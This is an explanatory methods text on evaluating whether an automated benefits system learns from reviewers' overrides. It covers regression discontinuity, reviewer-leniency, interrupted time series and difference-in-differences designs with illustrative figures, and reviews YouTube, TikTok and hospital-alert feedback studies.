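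The second scenario gave clear results mainly on the synthetic data. When the model decided 20% of cases, accuracy was 35.6 points lower just above the threshold than just below it, so the system was deferring cases that the model would have handled better. When the model decided 60%, accuracy was 48.5 points higher just above the threshold. The jump in accuracy at the threshold was close to zero when the model decided 40% to 50% of cases, and the whole system was also most accurate in that range. This is expected, because moving the threshold slightly gains nothing if the person and the model do equally well on cases at the threshold. On the real datasets, most jumps were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

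Palomba and colleagues also ran three checks. They looked for jumps at false thresholds, where the decision-maker doesn't change, and for jumps in a made-up outcome that deferral couldn't affect. They also checked whether the number of cases changed abruptly at the real threshold, which could mean somebody had manipulated the scores. The galaxy data showed jumps at false thresholds and failed most of the tests on the number of cases, because the scores clustered around one value. Some models make this problem worse. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a simple decision tree that produces only three scores, so there are no cases just above or below the cutoff.

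### Why the jump can miss uptake

An evaluator might look for uptake at the same threshold. Suppose the agency defers claims with an uncertainty score of 0.70 or more to a reviewer. The reviewer reverses the recommended refusal of a seasonal worker's claim at 0.71, while the system automatically refuses a similar claim at 0.69. The evaluator might then expect the next version to change its recommendations more often above 0.70 than below it.

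Claims just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, so a system that learns from overrides on one side will apply what it has learned to the other. Suppose the new version changes its recommendation on 12% of old claims on each side, and would have changed 2% without the overrides. The overrides therefore changed 10% of recommendations, but the difference between the two sides is zero, just as it would be if the developers had deleted the override log and the system had learned nothing from it.

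Palomba and colleagues assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This is reasonable for a fixed system, but uptake across a case class consists of such effects. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers* (Auerbach, Cai and Rafi, 2024) analyses what the jump at the cutoff measures when people with similar scores affect one another. If the spillover reaches much further than the range of scores the analyst compares, both sides of the cutoff receive about the same amount, so it cancels out and the jump measures only the direct effect of a person's own treatment. If the spillover's reach is much shorter than that range, the jump measures the total effect. In between, the jump mixes the two effects and can be close to zero even when both are large.

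A model that decides every claim is closest to the long-reach case. The direct effect is then what the new version does with a claim because it was trained on that claim. The jump therefore measures memorisation and leaves out learning that would help with other claims.

Some methods can estimate spillovers, but only if people were exposed to different amounts of them. In *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference*, Dal Torrione, Arduini and Forastiere (2024) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. They treated children of the same gender, grade and village as peers, and used the peers' poverty scores as well as each child's own. Being eligible raised a child's attendance by about 7 points, and having eligible peers raised it too. At the agency, every claim goes through the same model, so there are no separate groups to compare.

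The design can still answer the narrower question of whether an override affects the same claimant's next claim. This could happen if the system stores a note on each person's record. Suppose 30% of claimants just above the threshold receive an override and none below it do, and the system approves next year's claims 6 percentage points more often for the people above. Dividing 6 by 0.3 gives 20, so an override raises the chance of a later approval by 20 percentage points. This holds only if a review has no effect on later claims when the reviewer agrees with the system, and if what the system learns from one person's override has little effect on its decisions about other people.

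The evaluator needs the first claim's score from when the system decided whether to defer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that recovering past risk scores can require extra data collection. Later scores are a poor substitute because the override may have changed them. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be when a hospital alert system scores patients repeatedly and an analyst uses each patient's highest score. In one constructed example, alerts reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 4 points, but the regression discontinuity estimate was a 1-point increase. Using each patient's first score removes the error if early and late alerts have the same effect, but collecting more data or comparing a narrower range of scores does not.

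### Classes with different cutoffs

The agency could also compare case classes that have different thresholds. Suppose it defers seasonal workers' claims that score 0.60 or higher, but defers claims from people with two part-time jobs only at 0.80 or higher. Between 0.60 and 0.80, only the seasonal workers' claims then go to a reviewer. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains how to estimate a separate effect at each cutoff, but each estimate can miss uptake for the same reason as before.

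*Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) compares groups at scores between the two cutoffs, and illustrates the method with a subsidised student loan in Colombia. Since the groups may differ even without the treatment, the method uses the gap between them at lower scores, where neither group is treated, to estimate the gap that would exist between the cutoffs without treatment. It then subtracts this estimate from the gap observed there. The table shows how this would work at the agency.

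| Share of recommendations that changed (invented) | Scores below 0.60 | Scores from 0.60 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers, deferred from 0.60 | 12% | 12% |
| Two part-time jobs, deferred from 0.80 | 2% | 2% |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |

The subtraction gives zero because the system has also applied what it learned about seasonal workers to those with low scores. The agency should therefore compare the classes as a whole, which gives 10 points. But this comparison assumes that the two classes would otherwise have changed equally. This assumption is doubtful if the agency chose a lower threshold for seasonal workers because the system made more mistakes on their claims. It is more plausible if the thresholds differ for an unrelated reason, such as how many reviewers each regional office had, and if there are many classes to compare.

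### Reviewers who override at different rates

Some reviewers override much more often than others, and which reviewer gets a case may be a matter of luck. Economists have used this kind of luck to study bail judges, doctors and patent examiners. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to the method, uses the example of whether a patent makes a startup more inventive. Better startups get more patents, so comparing successful with unsuccessful applicants doesn't answer this. But within each specialist unit of the US patent office, the choice of examiner is effectively random. For example, many units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. Startups that happen to get a lenient examiner receive more patents for a reason unrelated to their quality. Using 32,514 applications, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that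 a first patent leads to more applications, approvals and citations later.

The examiner is the *instrument* in this design: something that changes the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. At the agency, the reviewer is the instrument and the override rate is the treatment. As in a randomised experiment, whole case classes have to be assigned at random. If the agency assigned individual claims at random, each large class would get nearly the same mix of reviewers, leaving little difference between classes to compare.

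Suppose an existing rota assigns each class to one of two reviewers for a quarter, effectively by chance. The agency calculates how often each reviewer overrode the system and, after the next update, measures how many decisions on neighbour cases changed.

| Average over classes (invented) | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Later decisions that changed | 9% | 6% | 3 points |

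The estimate is the second difference divided by the first:

(9 − 6) / (40 − 20) = 0.15

A 10-point increase in the override rate therefore changes another 1.5% of later decisions. The ratio of 0.15 is not the share of overrides that the system adopts. If each class has 50 deferred claims and 1,000 later claims, Reviewer A makes 10 more overrides per class than Reviewer B, and the system changes 30 more later decisions, or three for each extra override.

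Dividing Reviewer A's 9% by 40% would give 0.225, which is too high because it includes changes that would have happened without the overrides. If the effect is proportional to the number of overrides, the agency can estimate those other changes by extending the line down to an override rate of zero, which gives 6 − 0.15 × 20 = 3% of decisions. But proportionality is a strong assumption. A system's decisions might change only after many overrides in a class, and the data cover only rates between 20% and 40%.

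The ratio also applies only to overrides that Reviewer A would make and Reviewer B would not, which are likely to be the debatable ones. It does not cover obvious mistakes that both would reverse, though the system may learn from those more readily.

### What the reviewers must have in common

The calculation assumes that reviewers affect later decisions only through their overrides. Reviewer A may also write clearer notes, escalate more claims or know one of the developers, and any of these could account for some of the 3 points. Similarly, a patent examiner may affect how long an application takes as well as whether it succeeds, and a quick answer may itself help a startup. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with review time as the outcome. The agency could do the same with note length and the number of escalations. If it has many reviewers, it can then estimate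 the separate effects of overrides and notes, which it can't do with only two.

It should also check that the rota was close to random, by comparing what the classes were like before the reviewers received them. In the patent data, seven of eight characteristics, including earlier venture capital funding, were not significantly related to the examiner's leniency at the 5% level.

The second assumption, which economists call *monotonicity*, is that the reviewers differ in one direction, so that Reviewer A would override every claim that Reviewer B would. This can easily fail for overrides, because one reviewer may mostly reverse refusals while the other mostly reverses payments. Counting the two kinds of reversal separately helps, but reviewers may still disagree about which refusals are wrong, perhaps because they weigh the evidence differently or because one is less skilled. Goldsmith-Pinkham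 and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency.

Any claims that only Reviewer B would override enter the estimate with a negative weight. Enough of them could make the estimate negative even if every override had a positive effect. With many reviewers, a weaker condition is enough. For each claim, the reviewers who would override it must have a higher average override rate than those who wouldn't.

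Evidence from courts is mixed. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested the design's assumptions on court data and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. But a study of judicial panels cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that judges often violated monotonicity, though not severely enough to bias the results much. The agency can test monotonicity more directly than most courts can, by giving both reviewers the same 200 claims. Suppose Reviewer A reverses 80 of them and Reviewer B reverses 40. If 15 of Reviewer B's 40 aren't among Reviewer A's 80, each reviewer reverses some claims that the other doesn't, which violates monotonicity.

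With dozens of reviewers, override rates become unreliable. A reviewer who handled only a few classes may have a high rate just because those classes were difficult, and difficult classes may change more at the next update regardless of overrides. Leaving out the class under study when calculating its reviewer's rate solves this problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the UJIVE estimator, which does this and also adjusts for other differences, such as which office handled the class. The margin of error should reflect the number of classes the rota assigned, since 10,000 claims from 20 classes involve only 20 assignments.

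### Before and after a release

The agency should know when each version went live, even though it may not know who reviewed each claim. An *interrupted time series* compares the level and trend of a measure before and after such a date. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when randomisation isn't possible.

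This method works well when a system is retrained in separate releases. Reviewers make overrides every day, but a retrained model can change its decisions only when the agency releases it. If the share of seasonal claims that the system pays shifts halfway between two releases, something else must have caused the shift, such as a change in the claims. A system that learns continuously, or stores each correction in memory at once, has no single date when its decisions should change. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends the method for interventions that start at a clearly defined time.

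They also stress that analysts should decide in advance what kind of change to expect, a step that many leave out. If the agency switches all its offices to the new version on one day, it should expect a sudden step. If the offices switch one at a time, it should expect a change of slope. The usual formula allows for both, and a *Corrigendum* by Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) gives the correct version:

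Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Here Yₜ is the measure in month T, T₀ is the month of the release, and Xₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the existing monthly trend, β₂ the step at the release and β₃ the change in the trend. If the last term did not subtract T₀, β₂ would be the gap between the two trend lines at month zero, long before the release.

Suppose the share of seasonal claims that the system pays starts at 30% and rises by 0.2 points a month. In month 13 the agency releases a new version and the share steps up by 5 points, after which the old trend continues. The average is 31.3% over the first year and 38.7% over the second. Someone who compared only these averages would attribute a rise of 7.4 points to the release, but 2.4 of those points come from the existing trend.

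The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the release. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 24 monthly figures contain less information than 24 independent ones. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, whose example comes from ambulance care, notes that analysts usually need to adjust for this.

The agency can check the result by fitting the same formula at 20 earlier dates when it released nothing, each time using only data from between the nearest real releases. If these false release dates give steps of about 1 point, a step of 5 points at the real release is unusual. If several of them also give steps of 5 points, the measure varies too much to distinguish an effect of the release.

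Releases that left out the override log make even better false dates. If the agency once retrained the model with a script that failed to read the log, a step of 4 points at that release would suggest that ordinary retraining explains most of the 5-point step at the later one. This comparison is the design's closest estimate of what the update would have done without the overrides, although the two releases may have differed in other ways.

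An interrupted time series fails if something else changes on the release date. If the update also brings in better earnings data, the analysis shows the combined effect as one step, and repeating it with ordinary dates as false release dates would not reveal the mistake, however many were tried. The timing of the release can also mislead, because if developers rush out a new version after an unusually bad month, regression to the mean will produce some improvement by itself.

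### Heavily overridden classes and comparable ones

To account for other changes in a release, an evaluator can compare classes that had many overrides with classes that went through the same release with few. *Difference-in-differences* measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other. The effect of better earnings data then cancels out, as long as it is equal in both groups.

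The key assumption is *parallel trends*: without the overrides, both groups would have changed by the same average amount. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines it as

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the measure's values before and after the release without treatment, and A is the group a class belongs to. The groups can start at different levels, but group membership can't predict how much the measure would have changed without treatment.

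Suppose auditors check a random sample of claims each quarter and record how often the system was wrong.

| Error rate (invented) | Previous year | Quarter before the update | Quarter after | Change between the quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily overridden classes | 16% | 20% | 13% | −7 points |
| Comparison classes | 10% | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

The estimate is −7 − (−2) = −5, so the overrides seem to have reduced errors by 5 points. But reviewers override the system when they think it has made a mistake, so classes with many overrides are mostly classes where errors had been high. In the first row, errors rose from 16% to 20% just before the update. If that rise was temporary, errors would have fallen by 4 points without any overrides, and by another 2 points as they did in the other group. That would have brought them to 14%, so the overrides would account for only the last point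 of the drop to 13%.

Labour economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. The earnings of people who enter job training have often dropped shortly before. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) explains that people often decide to retrain in reaction to a temporary setback. Their earnings would have partly recovered without the course, but a difference-in-differences estimate counts that recovery as an effect of the course. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) concludes that the parallel trends assumption is likely to fail when decisions depend on past outcomes. This is a serious difficulty for override logs, because overrides respond to past outcomes almost by definition.

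The agency could instead use the previous year's average as its starting point. This gives (13 − 16) − (8 − 10) = −1, the right answer, but only because the temporary rise had completely passed by the quarter after the update. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) show in *Selection and parallel trends* that, in general, the more freely selection can depend on the past, the more an analyst has to assume about how outcomes vary over time. They also provide a way to gauge how large the resulting bias might be.

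Choosing comparison classes that also had a 20% error rate in the quarter before the update can make the bias worse. If those classes normally have a rate of 10% and had an unlucky quarter, their return to normal plus the general 2-point improvement would take them from 20% to 8%, a fall of 12 points. The heavily overridden classes fell by only 7, so the overrides would appear to have raised the error rate by 5 points. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies* warns that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others through regression to the mean. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly finds that comparing units with the same past outcome may not be enough if selection also depends on lasting differences between them.

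The usual check is whether the two groups' error rates moved together in earlier quarters. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) calls this a minimal requirement, since trends that were parallel before a policy might not have stayed parallel without it. The check needs several earlier measurements and is less informative when an error rate is near its limit, because a class with a 1% error rate can't improve by 7 points, however well the system learns.

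Analysts can use this check to set a range for the effect instead of treating it as pass or fail. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes one option, which is to assume that the later departure from parallel trends was no larger than the largest earlier one. The gap between the agency's two groups had grown by 4 points before the update, so the estimate of −5 becomes a range from −9 to −1, which just includes the true effect of −1.

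A better comparison group would be classes that had just as many overrides but whose overrides never reached the developers, for example because some offices recorded them in casework software that the training script doesn't read. Both groups would have had similar problems, including any temporary rise in errors, and would differ mainly in whether the developers received the corrections. The agency would still have to check that those offices didn't handle easier classes, and it may not have any offices whose overrides were missed in this way.

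### Ruling out other explanations

The records might show a change after an update for four reasons unrelated to the log. The facts behind a familiar kind of claim may change (data drift), as when seasonal wages rise. Scheduled retraining can alter decisions through chance and newer data. The caseload may change, as when a factory closes and hundreds of its workers apply at once. The model may also receive new outcome data, such as the results of fraud investigations, that identify which of its past decisions were wrong.

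Outcome data are especially hard to separate from overrides because overrides create some of those data. When a reviewer turns a refusal into a payment, the agency may later find out whether the claimant was entitled to it, whereas a refusal often produces no such information. If the model learns from outcome data created by overrides, this counts as uptake even if nobody has consulted the override log.

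The table ranks the designs by how well they exclude these explanations, assuming each design's assumptions hold. Regression discontinuity ranks second, but only for the question of whether an override affects the same claimant's later claims. It can't reliably detect learning that spreads through a case class.

| Design | Data drift | Scheduled retraining | Changed caseload | New outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
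| 1. Reviewer assignment | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, except for outcomes that the overrides produced |
| 2. Regression discontinuity (same claimant only) | Excluded near the cutoff | Excluded near the cutoff | Excluded near the cutoff | Excluded, except for outcomes that the reviews produced |
| 3. Difference-in-differences | Excluded if both groups drift equally | Excluded if it affects both groups equally, which is unlikely if one had unusually high errors | Excluded if the mix of claims changes equally in both groups | Excluded if the data affect both groups equally |
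| 4. Interrupted time series | Excluded if gradual | Not excluded, unless earlier releases left out the log | Excluded if gradual | Not excluded if the data enter with the same release |

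## What have tests of deployed systems found?

Outsiders can control whether a particular viewer's complaint reaches YouTube, though they can't rerun YouTube's updates without its viewers' complaints. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used this control to run a randomised test of whether YouTube responds when people reject its recommendations. Other researchers have since run similar tests on YouTube and TikTok with automated accounts. Hospitals are more like the benefits agency, because their staff override alerts and a separate team maintains the rules, but two recent hospital studies had no control group.

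### A placebo button on YouTube

YouTube viewers can press "Dislike" or "Not interested", tell the site not to recommend a channel, or remove a video from their watch history. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested all four options for Mozilla with 22,722 volunteers. Each volunteer installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations.

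In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned people to six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In the fifth, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button, so Mozilla could measure how often people gave feedback without the button.

People in the placebo group also rejected videos they didn't want, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have done without the signal. These recommendations serve the same purpose as the agency's Q₁, the version updated without the override log.

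Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. From December 2021 to June 2022, Mozilla collected about 163 million pairs that it could analyse. Graduate students at the University of Exeter rated 44,434 of them under a written policy, which Mozilla says covered several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject or similar political opinions. *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's summary page for the report, gives the reduction in bad recommendations compared with the placebo group.

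| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 bad recommendations in the placebo group, people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel" still got 57. *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative chapter of Mozilla's report, estimates that bad recommendations made up only about 2.3% of the placebo group's pairs. If the 43% reduction held for all pairs, the rate would fall from about 23 to about 13 in every 1,000.

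The percentages in the table come from the students' ratings. For most of the study, Mozilla chose the pairs they rated to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, rather than at random, partly to train a model that could rate the rest. This explains why the students judged 22% of their pairs to be bad. Mozilla still considers the comparison between groups valid, which is reasonable if it chose pairs by the same rule across the whole pool. If it had taken a fixed number of likely bad pairs from each group, the groups would have looked more alike than they were. The finished model recognised similar videos well, but Mozilla found it too inaccurate to measure the small differences between groups.

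The study's precision also depends on the number of people rather than on its 568 million recommendations, because Mozilla randomised people. Only 6,147 people rejected any videos, or about 1,200 in each group that had the button. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for investigating YouTube, so they may not represent viewers in general.

### What one rejection should change

In Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*, a YouTube spokesperson said that Mozilla's report did not take into account how YouTube's systems work. She said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

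Mozilla and YouTube disagree about which videos a rejection should affect. If a viewer rejects one horror compilation, Mozilla counts other horror compilations among those videos, while YouTube says it doesn't intend the controls to reach that far. Mozilla acknowledged that one rejection may not be a good reason to suppress a whole topic. The 11% for "Not interested" therefore shows that the signal had little effect on similar videos, but not that YouTube failed to do what it intended.

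"Don't recommend channel" allows a fairer test because the instruction is clear. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent the instruction. The signal evidently worked most of the time, but a system that always followed it would have recommended no videos from those channels. Some people may have returned to the channel through a search, which could have led YouTube to recommend it again, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

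The same signal was also the most effective when Mozilla looked only at similar videos from other channels. YouTube may be treating the instruction as a sign of a wider dislike, or responding to people watching less of that kind of video once they no longer see the channel, and either would count as uptake.

### Whether the effect wears off

Many of Mozilla's volunteers believed that YouTube stopped applying their feedback after a while. "Eventually it always comes back," one of them said. Another watched a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, then removed the video from their watch history, but kept getting recommendations for similar medical stories for three months.

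Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and after more than four weeks. It found no significant change in the buttons' effect, which doesn't suggest that the effect faded. Bad recommendations became less common overall as time passed, perhaps because popular videos changed or because YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of a person's interest in a topic. A study without a placebo group could have mistaken this decline for a delayed effect of the buttons.

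A button that prevents only 11% or 29% of unwanted videos from the start could still explain the volunteers' experience, because viewers would notice many unwanted videos three months later. To distinguish a weak correction that lasts from a strong one that wears off, researchers need to compare the effect over time.

Mozilla also tested whether an easier-to-use button would produce more feedback. People who saw the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much. It became significant when Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, but this selects people by the behaviour the button was meant to change. The result is plausible, and it fits the Boston clinicians' preference for the comment box over the help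 desk.

### Automated viewers who never change their minds

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same buttons with "sock puppets", accounts run by a program that imitates a real user. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. The program then repeated one strategy 40 times to try to remove the topic from the account's recommendations. For control accounts, it only refreshed the homepage.

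The researchers recorded each account's top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video, before and after these attempts. The table gives the share of homepage recommendations about the unwanted topic, averaged over the four topics.

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the homepage (control) | 26% | 34% |
| Not interested | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Delete videos from watch history | 26.5% | 7% |
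| Dislike videos already watched | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Watch politically neutral news | 26% | 16% |
| Don't recommend channel | 34.5% | 18% |

"Not interested" was the weakest signal in Mozilla's study but the strongest in this one. The researchers calculated that accounts using it saw an average of 88% less of the topic afterward. Those accounts also finished with about 90% less of the topic than the control accounts.

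The two strategies that targeted recommended videos through YouTube's menu differed in how far their effects spread. After an account used "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of its homepage recommendations came from channels it had blocked, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. After an account used "Not interested", none came from channels it had rejected, and at most 10% came from other channels on the same topic. In the terms used for override logs, both strategies would do well on a replay set, but "Not interested" had a much larger effect on neighbour cases.

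Several differences could explain why this button prevented 88% of unwanted recommendations in one study and 11% in the other. The automated accounts rejected the topic repeatedly and watched nothing else meanwhile. Mozilla's participants who rejected any videos averaged about five rejections each and went on using YouTube normally. The two studies also defined unwanted videos differently. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, but the number of rejections seems likely to matter. The benefits agency might likewise see almost no effect from five overrides in a case class and a large effect from forty.

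Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that Mozilla's volunteers could have distorted the results by watching videos like the ones they rejected, or by pressing YouTube's own buttons. Random assignment should have spread this behaviour fairly evenly across the groups, so it is unlikely to have created the effects Mozilla found. But it could have made them smaller, especially if people in the placebo group also used YouTube's buttons. The automated accounts avoid this problem, but they don't use YouTube the way people do, and each strategy had only five accounts per topic.

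None of the strategies significantly reduced the topic's presence in the recommendations beside a video. Mozilla also found weaker effects there than on the homepage, and suggested that YouTube relies more on the current video when choosing what to show beside it. A tester who checked only one of these places could conclude that the buttons work well or that they do nothing, depending on which one.

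### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy one TikTok account's viewing history to several new accounts. They recorded the data that the original account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same viewing history from the new accounts. TikTok personalised the new accounts as if they had watched the videos. In a check with four of these copies, the share of cooking videos in their feeds was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and much higher than in the feeds of new accounts without the copied history.

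Comparing cloned accounts comes close to having both P₁ and Q₁, since the clones start with the same history and differ only in the feedback they give. In the first test, six clones of an account that had watched cooking videos each went through another 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested".

| What the accounts did (first test) | Cooking videos in the feed |
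|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. The button had a strong effect even though those accounts watched each video first, which would normally count as a sign of interest. A viewer who dislikes a video will probably skip it anyway, so the button's additional effect is the drop from 16% to 4.75%, not the whole drop from 30.5%.

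The researchers then ran 15 experiments, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of them, "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five used the same procedure but showed no such advantage.

In the last phase, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if one of these accounts then saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that continued to reject it. Among accounts that had skipped the videos, relapses occurred in all five cooking experiments, four of the five on fitness and two of the five on sports betting. Relapses were less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested".

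A relapse in this sense does not clearly show that the earlier feedback had stopped affecting TikTok's recommendations, because the account had begun to watch cooking videos again and a system that follows people's interests should respond to that. Testing persistence alone would have required accounts that stopped pressing the button without showing any new interest. The lower relapse rate after "Not Interested" suggests a longer-lasting effect, but these accounts probably also saw fewer videos on the topic, so they had fewer chances to show renewed interest.

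Findings like these can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits were hard to reproduce and that their results were valid only for a short time. The platforms change their software without telling researchers, so a button may work differently from one year to the next.

### Viewers are not reviewers

Viewers are the only authority on whether they want to see a video, while a benefits reviewer applies rules to somebody else's claim and can be wrong about them. Viewers can also change their minds without having made a mistake. Because what they watch may contradict what they say they want, YouTube and TikTok have to weigh one against the other. The agency's system has no similar reason to discount a reviewer's decision.

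The bigger difference is that all three platform studies tested whether a person's feedback changed what that same person saw. The equivalent test at the agency would be whether an override affects the same claimant's next claim. When a reviewer corrects a decision about a seasonal worker, though, the agency wants decisions about other claimants to change. None of the studies tested whether one viewer's rejections changed recommendations to other people, so their methods are more useful to the agency than their percentages.

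### Hospital alerts after someone reads the comments

When a hospital repairs an alert, the change affects every clinician who would have seen it. The "cranky comments" study led its Boston hospitals to send override comments to the maintenance team daily. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of this arrangement at the same hospital group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and of a similar one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville.

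From January 2019 to June 2022, clinicians at the two organisations typed 623,270 comments while overriding alerts. They could also click on a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert and explain their reaction. This produced another 2,639 comments, which went straight to the teams responsible for the alerts.

Many comments described nothing the teams could fix. In a sample of 200 from both sources, about 22% explained why an alert didn't suit a particular patient, and 10% accepted the alert or supplied the requested information. About 19% were complaints that the alert should not have appeared, and 14% were complaints that it had gone to the wrong person. So a hospital could be using its comments well even if most of them led to no rule changes.

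Rubins and colleagues describe four repairs. In one, an alert warned that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. A clinician commented that the patient had already had one. The team checked the chart and found that the patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

Although this is a before-and-after comparison, the explanation is convincing because the comment identified a fault, the chart confirmed it, and the repair removed exactly the alerts that the fault had caused. A change in patients or staff is unlikely to have cut the rate by 97% at the same moment. But the fall doesn't show how long the fault would have lasted without the comment, since another clinician might have reported it the following week.

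In another case, a member of staff temporarily set an alert about a class of antidepressants to appear for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot, and the change accidentally went live. Complaints through the frowning faces arrived within minutes, and the team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Since then it has appeared in an average of 1.5 encounters a day. The help desk also received a report of the fault, but it reached the team much later, so without the faces the team would still have fixed the alert, but more slowly. The alert was appearing in about 500 encounters an hour, so even a few hours' delay would have meant many more false warnings.

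The effects of the other two repairs are harder to measure. Clinicians kept saying that alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, appeared for patients who didn't have it. The team rewrote the alerts to explain why they had appeared. The alerts came up just as often afterwards, and the evidence of improvement was anecdotal. The last repair was at a small hospital that didn't assign patients to teams. An alert about the missing team appeared for every patient, so the hospital group turned it off there.

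Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations. The cases show that comments can lead to repairs, but not how often. To estimate that, the hospitals would need to check a random sample of valid complaints and count how many led to a change.

### Why an alert can improve by itself

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) started from the number of overrides instead of the comments. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, from January to June 2023. They counted an override whenever a user neither accepted nor acknowledged an alert, a broader definition than replacing the system's decision. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode these about 95% of the time.

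A panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the eight whose numbers had been stable. Some had design faults, including one that asked physicians to check a patient's medicines before pharmacists had finished their part. Others existed to meet regulatory requirements, including a reminder about discharge planning that nurses overrode 86% of the time. The hospital had a reason to keep this reminder however often nurses dismissed it, so its high repeat-override rate doesn't show that nobody had noticed their objections.

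The researchers then investigated an alert that suddenly became more common in April 2023. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. They found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, and many of the alerts went to bedside nurses who thought monitoring isolation was someone else's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff only.

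The researchers write that the hospital made targeted improvements, but they give no figures from after the redesign. Even if overrides fell, the cause would be uncertain. The researchers chose this alert because its numbers had just risen sharply, so regression to the mean alone could have brought them down. Nurses might also have adjusted to the new masking policy. The missing beta blocker is a much clearer case because the team identified the exact fault that produced the unwanted alerts.

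A hospital could remove this uncertainty with the staggered design suggested for the agency, by choosing at random which alerts its team reviews first.

### Change, cause and persistence

The studies differ in which parts of the question they tested.

| Study | Did later decisions change? | Did it isolate the cause? | Did it test persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricks and McCrosky, YouTube | Yes, with 11% to 43% fewer unwanted recommendations | Yes, with random assignment and a placebo | Yes, with no significant change in the effect after four weeks |
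| Liu, Wu and Resnick, YouTube | Yes on the homepage, but not significantly beside videos | Yes, with control accounts | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok | Yes | Yes, with cloned accounts | Partly, because the accounts also showed new interest in the topic |
| Rubins and colleagues, hospitals | Yes, for individual alerts | By tracing particular faults, without a control group | Only for one alert, which remained rare after its repair |
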